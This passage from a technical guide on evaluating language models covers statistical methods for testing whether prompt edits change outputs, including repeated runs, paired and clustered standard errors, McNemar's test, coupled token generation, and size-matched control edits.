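$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{k}}$$

For $p=0.9$ and $q=0.7$, this gives the following approximate margins.

| Runs of each version | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.48 |
| 10 | ±0.34 |
| 30 | ±0.20 |
| 100 | ±0.11 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Estimating only the average effect over many items takes far fewer runs of each item, because the errors on different items partly cancel. The correction requires at least two runs of each version.

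The timing of the runs also matters. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, recommend repeating an evaluation about ten or more times on fixed inputs, then checking whether the result of a later change falls outside the normal variation. They warn that measuring only in the evening, when traffic is low, can miss variation that appears under heavier load. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, therefore runs the methods it compares on the same day. Alternating between source and perturbed inputs further protects against gradual changes in the service.

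More runs reduce only random error, so they don't help when the edit itself is faulty, which Cho and colleagues found can produce the same false alarm every time.

### A test for whole replies

Free-text replies need a comparison method that doesn't depend on a short list of labels. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a four-step test.

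1. Sample $k$ replies to the source input and $k$ replies to the perturbed input.
2. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Compute the similarity of every pair of source replies, and of every pair that contains one reply from each version. With 20 replies per version, this gives 190 similarities within the source replies and 400 between versions.
3. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ. The standard choice in the test is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The result is the effect size.
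4. Pool all the replies, split them at random into two equal groups and recompute the effect size. Many such shuffles produce the null distribution, the range of effect sizes to expect if the edit does nothing.

If $c$ of $B$ shuffles give an effect size at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

If 19 of 999 shuffles produce an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02. The procedure shuffles replies rather than similarities because each reply is used in many similarities, which makes them correlated. Shuffling requires no further calls to the model, which are usually the main cost.

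The test assumes that the replies are independent draws and that, if the edit has no effect, the labels "source" and "perturbed" are interchangeable. An update to the model between the two sets of runs would violate the second assumption. The test also assumes that the embedding is stable and that its similarities agree with human judgments of meaning.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on nine models by adding a role, such as "Act as a doctor", to a health question. They expected the answers to stay the same for four medical roles and to change for four others, including a comedian and a child. For GPT-4, none of the medical roles caused a statistically significant shift, but two of the other four did. For GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles and three of the others did. Roles that caused no significant shift may still have changed the answers, since a test with too few samples can miss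 a small effect.

The changes a test can detect depend on the similarity measure. When Rauba and colleagues compared four embedding models, three of the eight roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's Ada embeddings, but all eight did with each of the other three models. The doctor role's effect size was 0.21 with Ada, which was not significant, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the others, where every p-value was below 0.001. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the child and comedian roles generally caused larger shifts than the medical ones. This reasonably supports their ranking of the roles, but whether the medical roles met the invariance expectation still depended on the embedding.

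Those numbers also show that an effect size of 0.21 can be noise. With few samples, the divergence is above zero even when both sets of replies come from the same distribution. Reporting the average effect size from the shuffles beside the observed one would give readers a baseline.

For the refund decision, the evaluator could replace the embedding with a simpler measure that equals 1 if two replies reach the same decision and 0 otherwise. With this measure, the comparison misses changes when $p=0.5$, because step 2 leaves out the similarities among the perturbed replies. If the model grants the source request half the time and the perturbed request every time, 50% of pairs match both within the source replies and between versions. The effect size is then close to zero despite a large change. Including the similarities among perturbed replies, as the $(p-q)^2$ correction does, fixes this.

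### Finding the items that changed

An evaluator may also want to know which individual items an edit affected. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli compared model versions rather than prompt versions, pairing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

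For question $i$, the index divides the change in the share of correct answers by the standard error of such a change:

$$\text{RCI}_i=\frac{\hat p_{i,\text{new}}-\hat p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and a value below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. Cacioli estimates $S_{\text{diff}}$ for each pair of models from how well one random half of the ten runs agrees with the other half.

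For 1,048 questions in the Llama pair and 1,348 in the Qwen pair, both versions were wrong in all ten runs or both were right in all ten. Of the 652 remaining Qwen questions, the index classed 46.9% as improved and 39.0% as deteriorated, although overall accuracy rose by only 2.8 percentage points. The Llama result is less clear, because Cacioli reports the share of changed questions as 62.1% in one place and 44.7% in another.

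The method also works for edits if the evaluator keeps the model fixed and compares runs of the source input with runs of the perturbed input. However, using one standard error for all items is risky. For the Llama pair, $S_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.085, so a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. An item with a true probability of 0.5 in both conditions would show a change at least that large about half the time by chance. The pooled error is small because it includes the many questions whose answers never varied. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification but considers the analysis conservative, since using separate errors for each level of difficulty classified even more changes as reliable. The calculation for $p=0.5$ suggests that the analysis is too lenient for items of middling difficulty.

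An exact test on each item avoids the pooled error and is much stricter. If the model grants the source request in all ten runs, it must deny the perturbed request in at least five of ten runs for Fisher's exact test to find a significant difference at the 5% level. With many items, some will pass this threshold by chance, so the evaluator has to correct for the number of tests.

Cacioli could set aside items at the floor or ceiling to study the questions that varied, but when the evaluator expects invariance, a refund request that the model grants in all 20 runs is a success and belongs in the total. In the Qwen pair, the changed questions made up 86% of those that remained after the exclusions but only 28% of the full set. Ten identical answers are also weaker evidence of stability than they look, since an item with $p=0.9$ yields ten correct answers in a row 35% of the time.

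Selecting items by their first result can also make a harmless edit appear to cause errors. Suppose an evaluator edits only requests that the model decided correctly in a single run. A request with $p=0.7$ can enter the test, and the model will then get the edited version wrong 30% of the time even if the edit has no effect. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the items and new runs of both the original and edited versions to measure the effect.

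### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Greedy decoding seems to make repetition unnecessary, but hosted models can still vary at temperature zero. The AI company Thinking Machines explained in detail how this happens in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

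Rounding differences inside a language model are usually far smaller than in this example. They arise because the software chooses the order of addition partly according to how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on other customers' traffic. The server would produce identical results from an identical batch, but a single user can't control the batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from different text.

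Evaluators have less control over other causes of variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may send successive requests to different processors, and *Belief-State Engine* adds that providers may update a model without notice. GPT-5 also doesn't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports running it three times on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases varied for 10 requirements.

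Random variation affects close decisions the most. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities changed when four small open models processed the same prompt alongside different sets of other prompts. The changes were noticeable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1.

Even a perfectly repeatable output would hide most of what a sensitivity test is meant to measure. Suppose the refund model states its decision in a single token. Greedy decoding then shows a change only when a different decision becomes the most probable.

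| Probability of *grant*, source | Probability of *grant*, perturbed | Change | Greedy decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.52 | −0.47 | *grant* both times |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.02 | *grant*, then *deny* |

Only the negligible effect produces a flip, even though the other effect is large. The repeat flip rate is zero in both rows, so it doesn't reveal this mismatch. One fixed output per prompt shows which option is ahead but not by how much.

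Cacioli compared greedy answers with the index on 1,997 questions for the Llama pair. Of the 425 questions that the index marked as changed, 179 (42%) showed no change in the greedy answers. Of the 329 questions whose greedy answers changed, the index marked 83 (25%) as not reliably changed. This 25% is a share of the questions whose greedy answers changed, although Cacioli describes it as a share of the unchanged questions. Both percentages measure disagreement between the methods, not errors by greedy scoring, because the index can also classify noise as change.

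Greedy runs are still appropriate if the shop uses greedy decoding and the evaluator wants to know which decisions customers receive. To find out how close those decisions are to changing, the evaluator needs repeated runs at a higher temperature, or token probabilities if the provider supplies them.

### Repeating whole runs of an agent

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a calendar or a booking system, to complete a task over several steps. A different choice at an early step can change the steps that follow, so the evaluator has to repeat the complete run. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the starting state. If a refund agent records a payment in the first run and the second run uses the same database, the agent may correctly refuse to pay again.

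*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies this approach to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, an agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer, Bob. A program checks whether the booking system contains a confirmed reservation for Bob on the right flight. When an edit rewords the instruction, the expected relation is that the agent reaches the required end state with both versions, though it may use different tools or write a different message along the way.

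The main measure, $\text{pass}^k$, is the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass}^k=p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row 43% of the time. The probability of succeeding on every trial is a suitable measure for tasks in which even occasional failure is a serious problem. But to isolate the effect of an edit, the evaluator still has to compare the agent's success probabilities on the original and edited inputs.

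The pass rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% on the original instructions to 88.1% on the most heavily edited ones. Gupta ran the model 160 times at each of three levels of editing, so successes fell from 155 to 141. Because these runs repeat the same 20 tasks, a few tasks could account for most of the 14 additional failures. Gupta also ran each combination of task and test conditions only twice. Two runs can show that an agent is inconsistent, but they give only a very rough estimate of its success probability on a particular task. Gupta suggests four or eight runs for future work.

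Half of the runs included deliberate tool faults, such as timeouts and rate-limit errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also injects faults, with a probability of 0.2. Random faults make the test more realistic but add variation, since an agent may fail on the edited instruction only because a tool failed in that run. The evaluator can reduce this problem by running more repeats or by using the same random numbers to generate faults for both versions of the instruction.

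The edits combined several changes. The most heavily edited instructions could contain paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the task. More repeats would measure the total drop more precisely, but they couldn't show which change caused it.

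## What does comparing the same items in pairs add?

In a sensitivity test, each perturbed input is an edited version of a source input. Reporting only the average score before and after the edit ignores this pairing. Some questions are harder than others, which affects both averages. Subtracting each source input's score from the score for its edited version cancels the difficulty they share, so an evaluator can detect a smaller change with the same data.

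### One data set, two margins of error

Suppose an evaluator rewords 500 questions, expects the answers to stay equally correct, and runs a model once on each version. The model answers 400 of the original questions correctly and 385 of the reworded ones.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Wrong before the edit | 15 | 85 | 100 |
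| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, a net fall of 3 percentage points. Correctness changes on 45 questions, a flip rate of 9%.

An unpaired analysis uses only the totals, as if two separate groups of 500 questions had produced them. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{500}+\frac{0.77\times0.23}{500}}\approx0.026$$

or 2.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from −8.1 to +2.1 points. It includes zero, so the fall could be chance.

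A paired analysis gives each question a difference $d_i$, which is −1 for the 30 questions that turned wrong, +1 for the 15 that turned right and 0 for the other 455. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.09-0.03^2}{500}}\approx0.013$$

or 1.3 points, and the interval runs from −5.6 to −0.4 points. The fall is now statistically significant, although no run has changed.

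Pairing is a much older idea, but the recommendation to report paired standard errors for language models comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller's formulas compare two models on the same questions, and they work equally well for one model on two versions of each question. The gain comes from the last term of

$$\text{Var}(a-b)=\text{Var}(a)+\text{Var}(b)-2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)$$

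where $a$ and $b$ are a question's scores after and before the edit. The covariance is the share of questions answered correctly both times minus the share expected if the two results were unrelated, $0.74-0.80\times0.77=0.124$. The variance of the difference is therefore $0.1771+0.1600-0.2480=0.0891$. An unpaired analysis leaves out the 0.2480, and it would need about 1,900 questions per version to match the paired precision.

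Miller understates this benefit in a numerical example where two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12 each. The paired variance is given as 1/9, compared with 1/6 unpaired. The formula gives 1/12, so pairing halves the variance in this case. The same mistake affects a sample-size example, where the required number of questions should be 727, not 969.

### McNemar's test

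McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the questions whose correctness changed. If the edit makes no difference on average, a change is equally likely to go either way. With $b$ questions turning wrong and $c$ turning right, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-15)^2}{45}=5.0$$

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.025. An exact version treats the 45 changes as tosses of a fair coin and gives 0.036. The exact version is safer when few answers change. With only five changes, even a split of five to none gives a p-value of 0.06, so no result could reach the usual 5% level. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) treats any comparison with fewer than 20 such changes as too weak to test.

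Random variation between runs doesn't invalidate the test, because random flips also go both ways equally often when the edit has no effect. But opposite changes cancel in this test, as they do in an average, so the evaluator should report the flip rate alongside the result. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop in accuracy. A split of 30 to 15 gives the same p-value even with 50,000 questions, when accuracy would have dropped by only 0.03 percentage points.

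### What remains after pairing

Part of the remaining variance comes from differences in how questions respond to the edit, and part from the randomness of single runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Running the same text more than once separates them. Suppose that, for each version, correctness differs between two runs on 6% of questions. Prediction noise then accounts for 0.06 of the 0.0891 variance, and data noise for the other 0.0291.

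Random variation is therefore two-thirds of the variance after pairing. Before pairing, it was only about a fifth of the source score's variance (0.03 of 0.16), because most of the rest came from difficulty. This helps explain why two findings about repeated runs seem to conflict. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated results for the same item on a programming benchmark, so extra runs could reduce the variance of a single score by at most 5% to 41%. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the results are paired, so averaging over several runs helps a lot.

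For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with single runs. Either pairing or averaging over many runs alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing may help even more when one model answers two wordings of each question, because a question's difficulty should usually vary less between wordings than between models, but Wang did not test this.

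The balance also depends on temperature. On another programming benchmark, Wang found that data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. This fits Miller's warning against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. If a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every chance into 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it.

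In the worked example, five runs of each version would reduce the standard error from 1.3 to 0.9 points, but more runs could not bring it below 0.8. That limit applies if the 500 questions represent a larger population of similar questions. If the evaluator cares only about these 500, as with a published driving test, only random variation between runs matters, so the standard error is 1.1 points with single runs and approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

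### Ten edits of one question

Suppose the evaluator writes ten rewordings of each question and gets 5,000 differences with the same mean and variance as before. Dividing the variance by 5,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.42 points, but this assumes the differences are independent. A question that confuses the model in one rewording may well confuse it in others. If the evaluator also compares all ten rewordings with a single source run, a lucky guess in that run makes all ten look harmful.

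The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of edits per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between differences that share a source question. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same correction to scores on problems built from shared templates or seed items.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent differences |
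|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 points | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 points | about 2,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 points | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 1.33 points | 500 |

The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors with and without it for Anthropic models on MGSM, which contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping them by problem gave 1.62. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

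Those figures are for single scores. Pairing already removes shared difficulty, so for a paired test the evaluator has to calculate $\rho$ from the differences, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) does. In one of its comparisons of two models, $\rho$ was only 0.0002, but it still raised the variance by 19% because the 12,032 questions fell into 14 large subject groups.

The simplest remedy is to average the ten differences for each question and compute the standard error from the 500 averages. If the number of edits varies between questions, Miller's clustered formula does the equivalent job:

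$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j(d_{ij}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

$d_{ij}$ is the difference for edit $j$ of question $i$, $\bar d$ is the overall mean, and $N$ is the total number of differences. Adding up the deviations within each question before squaring the sum accounts for their correlation.

For a more complicated score, the evaluator can use a cluster bootstrap, which involves drawing 500 source questions at random with replacement, keeping all the edits and runs of each one, and recalculating the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, resamples its 489 groups of related questions 10,000 times this way. It uses the same draws for every model and condition, because separate draws would break up the pairs.

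Extra outputs can't make up for having few source questions. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has 20 items with 84 outputs each. For one effect on harmful replies, a standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and a cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper attributes the higher p-value to a few resamples in which harmful replies almost disappeared, and it kept 0.025 as its main result. The estimated direction was the same in 99.5% of the resamples, which is reasonable evidence for the direction, but a conclusion that depends this much on the method needs more items.

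An evaluator using regression software can easily include a separate baseline for each question but mistakenly group the runs by prompt version instead of by question when calculating the standard error. In *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2021) analysed the equivalent choice in economic experiments on matched pairs of villages. With equal numbers of observations, grouping by village gives exactly half the variance that grouping by pair does, and a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 16.5%. When they regrouped 372 published regressions by pair, the number of significant effects fell from 162 to 109. In the worked example, grouping by prompt version would shrink the standard error from 1.3 to 0.9 points.

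### Dividing a budget

With a fixed number of model calls, the evaluator can test more questions, write more edits of each question or repeat each run more often. For $n$ questions with $m$ edits each, $K$ runs of every edited version and $K_0$ runs of the source input, the variance of the average change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega_q^2+\frac{\omega_e^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{mK}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{K_0}\right)$$

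The first two terms measure how much the effect varies between questions and between edits of the same question. The last two measure the random variation in the edited and source runs. To continue the example, suppose the four values are 0.0150, 0.0141, 0.03 and 0.03, which add up to 0.0891. The table shows four ways to use 5,000 calls.

| Questions | Edits per question | Runs of each edit | Runs of the source | Standard error |
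|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.77 points |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.91 points |
| 500 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 points |

Adding questions reduces every term, so it is the best use of calls while suitable questions are available. The last row has the most edits but the largest error, because all nine edits depend on a single run of the source input.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more questions, as the first and third rows show. Random variation contributes equally to both rows because it depends on the total number of runs, but the third row has only a fifth as many questions to average over. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for model judges.

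Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reached the same order of priority from measurements on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance in the score, so Messing recommends adding questions until the pool runs out and only then adding prompt variants. That figure is for a single score, and much of that variation would cancel in a paired test.

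However, human work matters as well as the number of calls, and if people have to check every edit, repeating a run takes less work than adding a question. Using more edits also helps only if the claim covers a whole family of edits, such as rewordings in general, rather than one fixed edit, such as a particular sentence added to every prompt.

A good choice requires estimates of the four variances. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* recommends getting them from earlier results or from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. In its tests on school mathematics problems, the error predicted from pilots with 15 to 24 sources was usually between 12% below and 16% above the true value. But a pilot used 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 needed for the 100-problem evaluation it was meant to plan, so it is worthwhile only if several evaluations use its estimates.

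### Giving both runs the same random numbers

Pairing cancels differences in difficulty between items, but the two runs still draw their tokens independently, which adds random variation. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) remove part of this variation by using the same random numbers in both runs (*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*).

Their method relies on a standard way of drawing a token. The sampler adds a random number $U_t$ to the logarithm of each token's probability $p_t$ and picks the token with the highest total:

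$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_t\,(\log p_t+U_t)$$

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the model samples each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. In coupled generation, both runs use the same random numbers $U_t$ at each position, so they pick the same token whenever their probabilities match. Suppose one model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Any random numbers that make the first model pick A also make the second pick A.

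For one question, let $R$ and $R'$ be the scores of the two runs. The variances are related by

$$\text{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R-R')=\text{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(R-R')+2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{coupled}}(R,R')$$

Coupling therefore helps whenever shared random numbers tend to make both runs right or both wrong. Corvelo Benz and colleagues write this formula for questions drawn at random, so the covariance has to be calculated within each question and then averaged. Otherwise, the calculated gain from coupling would include a gain that comes from pairing.

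In the earlier refund case, a hardship story lowers the probability of a grant from 0.9 to 0.7. If the model answers with one token, independent runs with and without the story disagree 34% of the time, and the difference between them has a variance of 0.30. Coupled runs disagree 20% of the time, which equals the drop in probability, and the variance is 0.16, so they reach the same precision with 47% fewer runs. In a case this simple, though, an evaluator who can see the token probabilities could subtract them directly without sampling.

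On computer science benchmark questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the accuracy difference between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to within about 3.4 points. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

These experiments compared models that received the same prompt. They did not test the extension to one model given two different prompts. Both runs would then automatically share a vocabulary, which avoids one difficulty, but the replies may become misaligned. If the hardship story leads the refund model to begin with "Sorry", every later word shifts by one position and is sampled using random numbers intended for a different word. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in simulations, where shared random numbers reduce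 variance only if they are used for the same event in both runs.

Coupling can still reduce variance when the paired replies diverge. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, coupled two rules for excluding unlikely tokens, using one model and the same prompts. In one comparison on school mathematics, about 73% of the paired replies diverged within 256 tokens, yet coupling cut the variance to roughly a quarter of its level under pairing by prompt alone. In most of their other comparisons, the variance fell by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. Rewording a prompt may change the token probabilities more than changing the sampling rule does, so an evaluator should measure the reduction in a small trial before relying on it.

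The method also requires the evaluator to control the sampler, either by fixing the random numbers or by obtaining the token probabilities and doing the sampling, which many hosted services do not allow. Even a fixed seed may not be enough if other requests on the server shift the probabilities, so Khanbayov and Kurban processed one request at a time. With greedy decoding, there are no random numbers to share.

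Coupling affects the flip rate but not the expected change in accuracy. In the refund example, the flip rate is 20% for coupled runs and 34% for independent ones. The earlier correction for random variation doesn't work for coupled runs, because subtracting the 30% disagreement between independent runs of the same text would give −10%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a related effect when a model judge chose between pairs of replies. A Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent runs, but the original ranked first alone with coupled runs. An evaluator who reports flips or wins therefore has to state whether the runs shared random numbers.

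## How can an effect be traced to the intended change and not to rewording?

Repeated runs and paired comparisons can show that an edit changed a model's output, but not which part of the edit caused the change. To change the patient in a medical question from a man to a woman, an evaluator has to replace words such as "he" and "male". The new words may be rarer or longer than the old ones, and a model that reacts to any change of wording could change its answer for reasons unrelated to gender.

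*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of gender swaps and rewording on 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA, chosen after removing those in which gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The 14.9% figure alone could be mistaken for a measure of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.04), so the larger model did react slightly more to gender than to rewording.

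### One change, many wordings

In causal inference, treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same effect. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that without it, a person has no single outcome under the treatment, because each version may lead to a different one. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop after a few weeks and mothers who continue for months, with or without other food. The effect on a baby's weight at three months depends on which of these a study includes.

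For a prompt, let $x_{a,v}$ be the text in which a factor has the value $a$ and the wording $v$ expresses it. The assumption then requires

$$f(x_{a,v})=f(x_{a,v'})$$

for any two wordings $v$ and $v'$ of the same value. A prompt can present a patient as "28F", as "a 28-year-old woman" or through pronouns alone. If the model's diagnosis differs between these versions, "the effect of changing the gender" has several answers.

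Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, found a case in which the wording of an edit reversed the conclusion. They studied systems in which one model rewrites retrieved documents and a second model answers a question from the rewritten text. To test whether rewriting helps only because it brings out the correct answer, they replaced that answer with a placeholder. On one dataset, with the usual bracketed mask marker, the second model still scored 4.12 points higher than it did with the original documents (on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer), which suggested that rewriting had some other benefit. When they replaced the same answer with four other placeholders, including the word "thing" and the phrase "the answer was removed", the model scored 3.33 to 7.81 points lower than with the original documents.

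Yang and colleagues list three responses to this problem, taken from VanderWeele and Hernán's *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013). An evaluator can define the change so narrowly that only one wording fits, show that the effect stays the same when the wording varies, or estimate an average effect over several wordings. For the average, VanderWeele and Hernán consider effects defined over a distribution of versions that the researcher specifies beforehand. This is easier with prompts than with patients, because an evaluator can write ten ways of stating a patient's gender and run them all. Yang and colleagues chose a variant of the third response, comparing the edit with a rewording that leaves the factor unchanged.

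### A control edit of the same size

A control edit is a meaning-preserving edit of similar size to the targeted one. To create it, Yang and colleagues count the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the source input into the perturbed input, then divide by the length of the source. They ask GPT-5.2 to reword the source by the same percentage and give it the measured percentage after each attempt, for up to 50 attempts. If no attempt comes within half a percentage point of the target, they use the closest one below it.

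The size of a control rewording matters because larger rewordings cause more flips. Yang and colleagues reworded 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, three yes/no questions about each. From the smallest rewording to the largest, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a clinic visit. It stayed flat on whether the patient needed resources such as lab tests, because the model almost always answered yes. With only 100 descriptions, each rate is imprecise, but the rise on two questions is enough to make it risky to use a control that doesn't match the intended change in size.

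They also tried a control that was not matched for size, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to every description. One targeted edit added expressive language such as exclamations and "really". In the small Llama model, on the question about managing at home, this edit caused 26 percentage points more flips than the fixed sentence, but only 17 points more than the matched rewording. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the excess was 10 points over the fixed sentence and 2 points over the matched rewording.

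Matching worked well for small edits. Of the 200 controls for gender edits, 196 came within half a point of the target. When the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 controls came that close, and the rest were too small by 27 points on average. Some expressive rewrites were several times as long as the source, and no faithful rewording could change that much. Controls that are too small make it easier for the targeted edit to show a larger effect than the control, so they can produce a spurious effect but can't explain why a test found none.

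Two edits of equal size can still differ in where they fall and how much the changed words matter. One of the descriptions indicates gender only by the "F" in "28F", so the gender swap changes one token. Its control also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache". In the MedQA test, the control reworded one randomly chosen sentence, while the gender swap could change words throughout the question.

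### Testing the edit against its control

Each item now has three versions: the source $x_i$, the perturbed input $x_i'$ and the control $x_i^c$. If $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_i=d\big(f(x_i),f(x_i')\big)-d\big(f(x_i),f(x_i^c)\big)$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the targeted edit moved the output further than the rewording did. Yang and colleagues use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the mean $\Delta_i$ is above zero. A flip rate is a single number for the whole data set, so for this and similar measures they use a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples that keeps all three versions of each item together. For the flip rate, the p-value is the share of resamples in which the targeted edit's rate does not exceed the rewording's.

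The result depends on the choice of $d$. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a source question with probability 0.95 and to the edited question with probability 0.85. If the evaluator records only the more probable answer, the flip rate does not count this change, although the probability of "no" has tripled. Measures that use the probabilities detect it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for 0.95 and 0.85 |
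|---|---|---|
| Flip | Whether the more probable answer changes | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\sum_k P(k)\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$ | 0.051 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average divergence (base 2) of $P$ and $Q$ from their midpoint | 0.021 |
| Change in log-odds | $\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}$ | −1.21 |

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the answer probabilities before and after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit and changes if you swap $P$ and $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same if you swap them. Only the change in log-odds has a sign, so only it can show that "yes" became less likely.

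Mutual information measures how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it:

$$\sum_{a,b}\hat p_{ab}\ln\frac{\hat p_{ab}}{\hat p_a\,\hat p_b}$$

where $\hat p_{ab}$ is the share of items with answer $a$ before and $b$ after, and $\hat p_a$ and $\hat p_b$ are the shares of each answer separately. A high value is supposed to indicate stability, but the measure fails in two simple cases. If half the source answers are "yes" and the edit reverses every answer, mutual information is 0.69, exactly as if no answer had changed. If the model answers "yes" to everything both times, it is 0, as if the two sets of answers were unrelated. The phi coefficient, a correlation between the two sets of answers, distinguishes reversal (−1) from agreement (+1), but it is undefined when every answer is the same.

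Yang and colleagues compared the measures in a simulation. They started from a Llama model's real log-odds, added the same amount of random noise to the targeted and control versions, then added more to the targeted version to represent a real effect. The two divergences detected moderate effects reliably. The flip rate, mutual information and phi rarely detected them more often than chance, and the last two detected nothing when 99 of 100 answers were "yes". With no real effect, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

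### Measuring the direction of an effect

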